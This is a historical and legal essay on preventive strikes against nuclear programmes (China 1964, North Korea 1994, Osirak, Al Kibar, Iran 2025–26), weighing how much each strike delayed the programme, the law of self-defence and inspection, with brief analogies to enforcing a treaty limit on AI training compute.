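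In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed the government's first detailed study of whether a Chinese bomb would be as bad as Kennedy feared. He concluded that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. China could not strike the United States but was within range of American weapons, so its leaders would have good reason to be careful. In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on the proposed attack. He thought it would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. He also thought that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that the United States might not have found all the targets.

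American analysts wrongly assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they misidentified a site at Baotou as the reactor that would make it. The bomb used uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Johnson, relying on the same intelligence, described that plant as incomplete and possibly impossible to complete, when it had been producing highly enriched uranium since January. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant running.

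On 15 September 1964 senior advisers advised Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, to let China test rather than attack alone and unprovoked. Johnson agreed the same day, seven weeks before an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, but the ambassador assumed that China would have the bomb. China tested on 16 October. Burr and Richelson believe that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and they seem right, since China did not become the reckless nuclear power that Kennedy had imagined.

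Robert Johnson also thought other governments might tolerate an attack on a state that was openly violating a worldwide arms control agreement. No suitable agreement existed, and he expected China to test a nuclear weapon before one did. By the same reasoning, a compute treaty with wide membership could make force against a violator easier to defend politically, even if it did not make that force lawful.

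### North Korea, 1994

Thirty years later American planners knew their main target much better. In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, later told FRONTLINE (*ashton carter*, 2003) that the planners were very confident they could destroy the reactor and bury the plutonium without spreading radioactivity. Defense Secretary William Perry had no doubt about that either.

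They doubted that it would end there. North Korea had about a million soldiers near the border and thousands of artillery pieces aimed at Seoul. Ashton Carter expected the United States and South Korea to win a war within weeks, but with many tens of thousands of deaths. Pentagon planners put total casualties, including the wounded, at up to a million, according to the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*. Carter thought the risk worth running and would have warned North Korea that retaliation would mean the end of its regime. Perry set the plan aside without rejecting it and turned to sanctions. In FRONTLINE's *william perry* (2003), he said the government had been willing to risk a war but not to start one.

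American officials also had no idea where to find the undeclared plutonium that inspectors suspected North Korea had, which would have fitted inside a football, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *North Korea's Nuclear 'Threat'*. Bombing Yongbyon could not have destroyed it. Carter and Perry pointed out in *The Crisis Last Time* that the plutonium in the newly unloaded fuel would be just as hard to find once North Korea extracted it. A strike therefore had to come early to be useful, when the evidence of a weapons programme was still weak, which is a general problem with preventive attacks.

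South Korea would have suffered most from any retaliation. In April its defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that another war would wipe the country out, according to a declassified cable released by the National Security Archive (2014). Kim Young-sam, the president at the time, later said in a radio interview that American ships had been waiting for the order to bomb Yongbyon and that only his objection had stopped them, according to *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994* (Na, 2009). In Perry's account, officials were briefing President Bill Clinton on ways to reinforce the troops in South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea with an offer to freeze the programme. Nothing in that account suggests that a strike was hours away, so Kim probably overstated his role, though he was right that the Americans could hardly have attacked without him.

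All this made the American threat harder to believe. North Korean leaders could see how much the other side stood to lose from a strike, and they made those losses look greater by calling sanctions an act of war and threatening to turn Seoul into a sea of flames. Perry's reinforcements would have helped, because better-prepared forces would have suffered fewer losses, making it more plausible that Clinton would accept a war. But North Korea might have taken the reinforcements for preparations to invade.

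The United States never publicly threatened preventive action against China. When an official suggested in September 1964 that the secretary of state might hint at it in a speech, Robert Johnson objected that the warning would help China foil an attack and justify its bomb. A government that relies on surprise loses some of it by making a threat. The government also has to know what it would hit, and in 1964 a well-informed Chinese official would have had reason to doubt that the United States knew.

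### Self-defence and the meaning of "imminent"

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51. That article preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately, which is why governments write to the Council after they launch strikes.

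Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it may use force in self-defence. Some read Article 51 literally and say it must. Others allow force against an imminent attack, citing the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote afterwards that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use this test, and the Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026) cites Webster in discussing this year's war with Iran. A few lawyers would also permit force against graver but more distant dangers. Most international lawyers consider that view untenable, according to the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose analysis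 Middle East Eye summarised in June 2025.

Webster's standard of imminence came from a dispute over a steamer, and a state that waits until a nuclear missile is on the launch pad may have waited too long. Some lawyers have therefore proposed to measure imminence by the last opportunity to prevent an attack instead of by the time left before it. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, sets out two conditions for this looser test. The opponent must have irrevocably decided to attack once it has the weapon, and there must be no later chance to stop it and no peaceful alternative. The test seems a reasonable response to the speed of a nuclear attack, but it requires proof of the other government's intentions, which inspectors do not supply.

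### From Osirak to Al Kibar

Twelve days after the raid on Osirak, the UN Security Council strongly condemned it in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council's voting record shows that all 15 members voted for the resolution, including the United States, Israel's closest ally. The Council also noted that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called on it to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, but imposed no sanctions.

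By contrast, few leaders condemned Israel when it bombed the reactor at Al Kibar in Syria in September 2007. Fuhrmann notes that some observers took this as a sign that other governments secretly welcomed the attack. They may well have, but their silence is weak evidence that the law has changed. Customary law changes when states behave in a new way because they believe the law allows it. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, so for more than a decade other governments had no legal claim from Israel to accept or reject.

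### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Israel's army called its attack a pre-emptive strike. Milanovic thought the attack almost certainly illegal, and *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, also concluded that it did not qualify as self-defence. Völkerrechtsblog found that it failed even the looser test, since nobody had produced concrete evidence that Iran's leaders were committed to a nuclear attack or that the last chance to prevent one had come. Governments were less critical, and the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, according to Just Security. Israel's letter to the Security Council, sent four days into the war, contained little legal detail, according to Orakhelashvili in *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel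 and Iran*.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* suggested a different defence. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct fire in 2024, and if they were still at war in June 2025, Israel would not have needed a new justification for using force, such as an imminent Iranian attack. The laws of war would still have governed its choice of targets.

The United States adopted this argument the following year. On 28 February 2026, it and Israel attacked Iran again, and both invoked Article 51 in letters to the Council dated 10 March (Meletis, 2026, *At the UN, the attack on Iran*). The United States (2026) described the campaign as the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict and claimed to be defending both itself and Israel. A State Department memorandum from April, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026),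 adds that Israel had asked for help, a request normally required for collective self-defence.

The argument that the attacks continued an existing war has some factual basis for Israel, because Iran had fired missiles at it and supported armed groups that attacked it. *Yes, Israel's war with Iran is legal*, published by JPPI, a policy institute in Jerusalem, makes mainly this argument. The United States has a weaker case. It entered the open fighting by bombing Iran in June 2025, and if that attack was unlawful, the next one does not become lawful by continuing it. Iran had already told the Security Council in a letter that the American claim of collective self-defence was unfounded (United Nations, 2025).

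Self-defence also has to be necessary and proportionate. There had been no large-scale fighting for eight months before February 2026, and President Trump had said the earlier strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. That makes it harder to argue that a second campaign was necessary on nuclear grounds. The campaign's stated aims also included destroying Iran's missiles and navy, and the opening attack killed its Supreme Leader, as D'Alessandra notes in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A government can more easily defend such targets if it claims to be fighting a wider war, but its attack is then no longer a limited act of nuclear enforcement.

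### Who gets to decide

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General from 1997 to 2006, said in remarks that Iranians.global quotes that governments wanting to act early should take their evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive action. If the Council refuses, he argued, there is by definition still time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. This is a good argument against haste, but it is less convincing when the Council refuses only because of one member's veto, which can protect a state whether or not the danger is real.

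The accused state may even cast that veto itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The Council could condemn Israel in 1981 because Israel had no veto and the United States chose not to use its own. In 2026, the United States could have vetoed any resolution condemning it.

If states enforce a rule on their own judgment, nobody can block them, but they act on evidence that nobody else has checked. Neither this arrangement nor enforcement by the UN Security Council would work well for a limit on training compute. The United States and China could veto any Council action against themselves. Some draft AI treaties appeal to self-defence instead, which would leave each state to decide when a training run justifies force. A mistake like the one about Baotou could then lead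 to an attack on a country with nuclear weapons.

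## Osirak, 1981: what the strike delayed and what it set off

People still disagree about whether the raid on Osirak worked. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that they had delayed an Iraqi bomb by as much as 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter reports both remarks in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), but thinks the raid caused no substantial delay. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, treats the raid as a warning about miscalculation.

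### The reactor and the people watching it

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and began negotiating with France for a reactor around the end of 1974. It first asked for a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. The Iraqis called it Tammuz-1. Italy supplied shielded rooms in which Iraq could have separated plutonium from used uranium.

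Inspectors had to watch for Iraq taking the reactor's fuel, uranium enriched to 93 percent and therefore usable in a bomb, or using the reactor to make plutonium in secret. Gruemm, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department, explained in *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981) why he thought inspectors would have caught either. France had delivered only about 12 kilograms of the fuel, less than half a significant quantity, so two or three visits a year were enough. When more fuel arrived, the IAEA meant to visit every two weeks, and later to install cameras. Making much plutonium would have required changes visible to anyone looking into the reactor pool, and a great deal of extra fuel from France. French technicians also worked at the site and filed daily reports, and according to Reiter, Iraq had agreed to let them inspect it until 1989.

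Israel had reasons not to rely on this. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. When France offered Caramel, a new low-enriched fuel that would have been useless in a bomb, Iraq insisted on the original fuel. After Iran's air raid in September 1980, Iraq kept inspectors away for several months. They returned in January 1981 and worked partly by torchlight because of a wartime blackout, though they found all the fuel. Roger Richter, who had worked for the IAEA, complained in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* (1981) that inspectors had to announce their visits and that Iraq had received only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors since 1976. His critics pointed out that he had never been assigned to Iraq.

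The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman raised a more serious problem. He thought safeguards worked well as long as a state respected them, but any state could leave the treaty on three months' notice. Gruemm partly agreed. He wrote that the main deterrent was the penalty a state expected if it was caught, and asked whether the Security Council's penalties were as effective as the inspections. North Korea's announcement in 1993 that it would leave the treaty suggests that Ne'eman was right to worry.

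According to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005), Israel spent seven years on diplomacy and covert action before it turned to its air force. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, which had not yet started up, in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann. The Security Council condemned the raid, and Iraq opened talks with France about a replacement. The talks were slow because the Iraqis seemed unsure what site and fuel they wanted, according to a British telegram from December 1981 summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023). France never rebuilt the reactor. The fuel survived the raid, and inspectors accounted for all of it in November 1981.

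### A delay between two unknown dates

A strike's effect is the gap between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a nuclear programme the obvious measure is

delay = date of the first bomb after the strike − date of the first bomb without the strike.

Iraq never built a bomb, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. Anyone who gives a figure for the delay has therefore estimated two dates, even if only one appears in the argument: when Iraq would have had a bomb without the strike, and when it would have had one after the strike if the programme had continued.

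The date by which Iraq would have had a bomb after the raid is less controversial than the date without the raid. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) suggests that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer gives about the same date in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to Get the Bomb* (2016). Suppose it was 1995. If Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb in 1987, the raid delayed it by eight years. If Iraq would have needed until 1995 anyway, the raid caused no delay, and if France and the IAEA would have kept Iraq from ever building a bomb, the raid brought one closer.

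### The case for success

The raid removed the only reactor that might have given Iraq enough plutonium for a bomb in the 1980s. Ford, an American fighter pilot who interviewed senior Israeli policymakers, estimates that it delayed Iraq's programme by at least five to ten years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), which draws on captured Iraqi records, puts the delay at several years. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's most capable defender, argued that it forced Iraq to try enriching uranium instead, which its engineers failed to do. Suppliers also became more cautious. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, note that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid.

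The raid's defenders can also argue, without relying on plutonium, that it ended deliveries of weapons-grade uranium to Iraq. A working reactor would have needed more fuel, which under the original contract meant more of this uranium. The IAEA was planning for a time when Iraq would have more than a significant quantity of it. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a bomb made from the reactor fuel they already had, and a larger stock would have made that easier.

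Even a short delay might have mattered a great deal. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argued that the raid held Iraq back just long enough that Saddam had no nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait, and he lost his programme in the war that followed. If Pollack is right, the raid spared the American-led coalition a war with a nuclear-armed Iraq, though Israel could not have planned on these events in 1981.

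### How much plutonium, and who would have noticed

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differ by a factor of 25. The last column below shows how long Iraq would have needed at each rate to accumulate 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
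| French | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Gruemm, for the most productive arrangement | 8 to 16 kg | 6 to 12 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 4 months |

Much of the disagreement is about how openly Iraq would have cheated. The CIA thought that Iraq could raise plutonium output from 1 kilogram a year to as much as 10 by rebuilding the area around the reactor core, but that it could hardly do so without the IAEA or the French noticing. Gruemm's high figure also depends on conspicuous changes, and on fuel deliveries that France would have had to report. Iraq could perhaps have made plutonium quickly or secretly, but probably not both. Even at 2 kilograms a year, it would have had to deceive the French technicians for four years.

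Reiter adds that France would have cut off the fuel as soon as it detected cheating, which would have stopped the reactor. He also expects that France would have switched Iraq to Caramel once the new fuel was on the market. This is plausible but unproven. France took its firm stand on Caramel only in December 1981, six months after the raid and under François Mitterrand, who had become president in May. Nobody knows whether it would have been as firm if the reactor had been finished and Iraq had been a paying customer.

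A fuel cut-off would also have done nothing about weapons-grade fuel already in Iraq. If Iraq had received enough, it could have left the treaty and kept the fuel, as Ne'eman feared. Iraq's 1990 order to use the safeguarded fuel shows that this was a real possibility, and Reiter's case is weaker on this fuel than on plutonium.

Reiter's last argument is that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even with enough plutonium, because its scientists had not yet worked out how to build one. This assumes that the prospect of plutonium would not have sped up their work. According to Albright's *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), Iraq formally decided in 1988 to build nuclear weapons because it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years. If it had expected plutonium in 1985, it might have started on the weapon sooner. Iraq's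 lack of a bomb in 1991 is therefore poor evidence for either side.

### Iraq's secret programme, 1981–91

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid prompted Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also left it with a harder and slower technical route. Before the raid, Iraq's pursuit of a weapon had been "both directionless and disorganized", according to her study, as quoted by USC Dornsife.

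In September 1981, within three months of the strike, President Saddam Hussein brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar and told him to build a nuclear weapon in secret. The regime had imprisoned Jafar in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. The new programme had its own organisation, staff and ample funding, according to Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in the New Statesman. Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reiter reports that Jafar had advised Saddam that leaving would look like a confession and that Iraq should "stay inside and learn how to deceive them".

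Iraq then spent years on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb. Iraq's first full-scale plant, at Al Tarmiya, was meant to produce 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, less than a significant quantity. By August 1990 the plant was at least a year behind schedule, and Albright doubts it would have produced its first 15 kilograms before 1992. Another group worked on centrifuges with help from German experts, but was still a few years from a working plant when the Gulf War began. Iraq also planned a secret reactor to produce plutonium, but never got beyond studies.

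Mismanagement slowed all of this. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the scientists promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. They eventually blamed a government agency under his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam put Kamil in charge of them.

After the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders wanted a bomb within six months, made from fuel under IAEA safeguards, including the French fuel that had survived the 1981 raid. The work had fallen months behind by January 1991, when allied bombing stopped it, and Albright thinks Iraq was unlikely to finish before the summer or the end of that year. Iraq was perhaps six to twelve months from a single device made with diverted fuel, and at least two years from one made with its own uranium. In ten years it had produced only a few grams of weapon-usable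 material, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

The programme's rate of growth is less certain than the usual figures suggest. Reiter reports an increase from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, figures he took from Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear physicist. Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. Hamza also gave a different figure, 12,000 staff within six years of the raid, which the History News Network repeats.

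Better evidence supports the figure of 7,000. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that David Kay, who led inspections in Iraq, told the US Senate in October 1991 that the programme had about that many scientists, plus some 20,000 workers. Estimates of the cost started at about $5 billion and later doubled. The programme certainly became much larger, but the raid can't explain all of the growth, which took place over ten years and probably came partly after the 1988 decision to build weapons.

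### Delay, displacement and motive

A strike can delay a programme, displace it to hidden sites, or change how badly a government wants a nuclear weapon. For Osirak, the evidence is strongest for displacement. After the raid, Iraq's most promising route to a bomb shifted from a reactor with French staff and regular inspections to plants that Iraq never declared. Inspectors still came twice a year to Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak had stood, but they checked little more than a quarter of the site, and the IAEA had no hard information about secret work elsewhere. Governments that thought the raid had solved the problem had little reason to look harder.

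Iraq might have built secret plants anyway. Its scientists had been studying enrichment before the raid, and inspections at Osirak would have given them a reason to work elsewhere. But Jafar told inspectors that the raid was a good catalyst for enrichment and that the programme could not have gone ahead without it. The Duelfer Report, the findings of the CIA's investigation after the 2003 invasion, likewise concluded that losing the reactor compelled Iraq to pursue enrichment more secretly. Lewis (2005), in *Osirak Revisited*, quotes this and says he would rather face a plutonium reactor under safeguards than a hidden enrichment programme. That preference seems sensible if France would have stayed and controlled the fuel, but less so if Iraq was going to seize it. A government considering bombing a declared data centre would face a similar choice, because the next one might be hidden from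 inspectors.

Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid. In March 1979 he told senior officials in private that he wanted one so that Israel could not use nuclear threats to stop a long conventional war, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, conclude that his interest in the weapon was mainly offensive. Some of his scientists say that he became more determined after the raid. They had an obvious interest in presenting the programme as a response to Israel, but it received a separate organisation and money within months of the raid, which supports their account. Saddam seems to have made the bomb a priority only after June 1981. The main evidence that he did so earlier is an order to build a weapon that he supposedly gave in December 1979, which Reiter takes from Hamza's memoir.

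Delay was the purpose of the raid, but it is the hardest of the three to establish. The raid left Iraq with a slower method, which would delay a bomb, and a larger effort, which would speed one up. If Iraq could have deceived the French and the IAEA, or planned to seize a large stock of fuel, the raid probably delayed a bomb by several years. If the safeguards would have held, it caused little or no delay and may have brought a bomb closer. If Iraq was on course for a bomb in 1995 after the raid, Barak's figure of a 15-year delay implies that it would have had one by about 1980 without the raid, before the reactor had started up.

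### Other attacks

Evidence from other attacks helps only a little. Fuhrmann and Kreps compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that the peacetime raids modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks achieved less, because they often failed or missed important sites that the attackers did not know about. In their 2012 summary, they explain that Israel could destroy the Iraqi and Syrian reactors because each country had concentrated its facilities in one place. Both countries also depended heavily on foreign help, which made rebuilding harder. The raids that caused delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when the legal case for self-defence is weakest.

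Israel carried out the only two of these attacks that took place in peacetime, and each destroyed a single reactor that had not yet started up. One was Osirak, so the average depends partly on the disputed delay. The other cases range from sabotage in occupied Norway to the bombing of Iraq in 1991, when the attackers were trying to win a war as well as to stop a weapons programme. Sixteen cases this varied can show that strikes sometimes cause delay, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how long a future strike would delay a programme.

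In a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer nevertheless suggests that a strike's effect depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with very little nuclear technology may give up because rebuilding costs too much. A state that is further along may be discouraged or may try harder. One that can already produce bomb material may speed up, because it can rebuild quickly and has more invested in the programme. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and Iraq's mixed result fits the middle group. But Iraq's government was also unusually inefficient, and the programme might have gone much faster under a competent one.

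## Syria, 2007: a strike on a reactor that inspectors had never seen

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor at Al Kibar in Syria that inspectors had never heard of. As far as anyone knows, Syria started nothing new after the strike. Iraq had started a secret weapons programme within months of losing its Osirak reactor, which inspectors had been visiting for years.

### How the reactor came to light

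Al Kibar lies near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, and IAEA documents call the site Dair Alzour. Syria's safeguards agreement, signed in 1992, required it to declare any nuclear plant. Syria did not declare this one, so inspectors had no reason to go there. American analysts had noticed a large, odd building in satellite images but had not worked out its purpose. In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside the building. They showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as gas-cooled, with graphite to slow the neutrons and an electrical output of 5 megawatts.

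Reactors of this type run on natural uranium, so a state can make plutonium in one without enriching anything. The Yongbyon reactor gives off perhaps 25 megawatts of heat, and each megawatt sustained for a day leaves a little under a gram of plutonium in the fuel. If the Syrian reactor had performed as well and run for 300 days a year, it would have made about

25 × 300 × 0.9 grams ≈ 6.8 kilograms of plutonium a year.

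By the summer of 2007 the reactor was close to starting up. Once it was running, Syria would have needed about 14 months to make a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kilograms), and more time to separate it from the fuel. Israel had less time to act, because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates.

### Strike, diplomacy or the IAEA

President George W. Bush's advisers weighed an American air strike against exposing the reactor and taking the case to the IAEA and the Security Council, with force in reserve. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the strike, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice opposed it. The intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for separating plutonium or any work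 on a bomb. Four years earlier the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Bush told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he preferred diplomacy. According to Bush's memoir, as cited by Arab News, Israel bombed the site after failing to persuade the Americans to do it.

"Low confidence" meant that the analysts lacked evidence, and they may not have found the right place. In 2026 the IAEA linked three other locations to the reactor and reported that Syria had used one of them to store construction materials and for "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used fuel. Syria apparently did intend to have a reprocessing plant, though the Americans had hesitated because they saw no sign of one.

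If Israel had referred the matter to the IAEA, Syria would have learned that its reactor had been discovered. It could then have argued about inspectors' access, as North Korea had, while its engineers finished the reactor.

### Why everyone kept quiet

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Israel did not acknowledge the raid, and the US government said nothing about it in public until the following April. Syria complained that Israeli planes had entered its airspace, and later said they had hit a military building with no nuclear purpose.

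Israeli officials reasoned that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would feel less pressure to avenge a loss he could deny. If Israel had boasted about the raid, he would have had to choose between a war he would probably lose and a public humiliation. He did not retaliate, so the officials may well have been right. But Israel announced its 1981 raid on Iraq at once, and Iraq did not retaliate either, though it was busy fighting Iran. Israel's silence in 2007 probably made restraint easier for Assad, but he had other reasons for it too.

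Syria used the same silence to get rid of the evidence. It levelled the site within about seven weeks of the strike, leaving very little for inspectors to examine. According to VOA's *Syria's Nuclear Reactor*, White House press secretary Dana Perino said this cover-up strengthened American confidence that the reactor had no peaceful purpose.

### The investigation, 2008–2011

The United States briefed the IAEA on 24 April 2008, more than seven months after the strike. ElBaradei (2008) deplored this delay in *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, and reminded Syria of its duty to report any nuclear facility it planned. He also accused Israel of "undermining the due process of verification", as quoted in Ynetnews' *IAEA head slams US for holding back info on Syrian reactor*.

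Inspectors went to the site that June, on a visit scheduled for three days. Their samples contained chemically processed particles of natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. This was hard to believe, because munitions makers use depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The particles also did not match any material Syria had declared, according to an IAEA (2010) report. Syria had bought pumps and large quantities of graphite and barite, a dense mineral that builders add to concrete as a radiation shield. It said all of this was for civilian use, but its account of the barite contradicted other information the IAEA had.

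Syria did not let inspectors return to Al Kibar. *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) recounts that the United States urged ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, to request a special inspection, but that he did not. Amano's staff instead checked the American intelligence against public information, and in May 2011 he reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor. According to Hibbs, the IAEA's experts were virtually certain, and its lawyers added the qualification out of caution.

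On 9 June 2011 the Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. Only 17 of the 35 members voted in favour, while 6 voted against and 11 abstained. Some of the developing countries that did not vote in favour objected that "very likely" was too weak a basis for such a finding. Hibbs thinks the more basic problem was that many of them no longer trusted the IAEA's technical judgement. Russia and China voted against the referral, so the Council would do nothing.

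Even some supporters of the resolution doubted the American argument that the reactor threatened world peace. It was a strange argument to make in 2011, four years after Israel had destroyed the building. The strike had removed the danger, and with it the most urgent reason to punish Syria.

### What inspectors found after Assad

The case made little progress for more than a decade. In 2024 Assad's government let inspectors take samples at three related locations, and the samples contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised inspectors unrestricted access, according to Kroepke's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (2025). Excavators at Al Kibar later uncovered pipes and other cooling infrastructure of the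 kind a reactor needs.

Inspectors made a bigger discovery at a hidden store outside Damascus, which Syria told the IAEA about in July 2026. They had to "tear down walls" to reach the material, the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, told reporters (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, and established that Syria had made the fuel on its own territory (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The uranium amounted to more than seven significant quantities, and Syria had declared none of it. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so Syria seems to have had a complete first load ready when Israel bombed the Syrian reactor, and to have kept it for almost 19 years.

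Intelligence services also contributed to this discovery. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching a place they called Site 99, where they believed Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project. Israel bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell and later threatened to bomb the site again. The United States asked Israel to wait and brought in the IAEA. One American official described the contents as yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, and "leftovers". The reporting suggests that Site 99 is the store that inspectors opened. If so, the intelligence services had found the right place but had not realised that it held finished reactor fuel. Inspectors established this within a few weeks, once a government was willing to let them in.

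On 9 September 2026 the Board declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that no member objected. Murphy (2026) reports in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* that Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very good at making material for weapons, but said the old government's intentions "cannot be judged".

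Nobody has publicly established where the uranium came from, and Britain told the Board in a statement that it still wanted to know (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). North Korea's role is also unresolved. The United States says that North Koreans helped build the reactor, but Pescali (2026, *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*) points out that the UN no longer has a panel that could trace their involvement. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in 2024.

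### Was it right to bypass the inspectors?

The results give defenders of the strike a strong case. Syria lost its reactor just before start-up, did not retaliate, and is not known to have built another. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* argues that the raid denied Assad a ready source of plutonium. The militant group Islamic State later captured the area around Al Kibar and held it for about three years. The raid may also have kept a working reactor out of the group's hands, though nobody could have planned on that in 2007.

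Amano told a closed meeting in 2011 that the case should have gone to the IAEA and that nobody should have used force. ElBaradei had said much the same. Their complaint covers both the decision to withhold the evidence before the strike and the separate decision to keep withholding it afterwards.

There was a good case for secrecy before the strike. Syria stonewalled inspectors for some 16 years over a reactor that no longer existed, and it would have had even more reason to do so while it could still finish one. But a single visit would probably have settled the facts, because a nearly complete reactor is hard to disguise from people standing inside it. If Syria had refused a visit, the refusal and the photographs would have given the Security Council a current danger to deal with. Bush's preferred plan relied on this kind of pressure, but nobody tried it.

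ElBaradei's complaint is much stronger for the period after 6 September, when there was no longer any surprise to protect. If the United States had handed over its photographs that week, inspectors could have asked for access while the wreckage was still there. Syria might well have refused, but it would then have been clearing the ruins while a request for inspection was pending. The Americans held the photographs back because they feared that publicity would provoke Assad into a war. That was a serious reason, but the delay meant losing most of the physical evidence. With better evidence, Amano might not have needed the words "very likely", though Russia would probably have protected Syria anyway.

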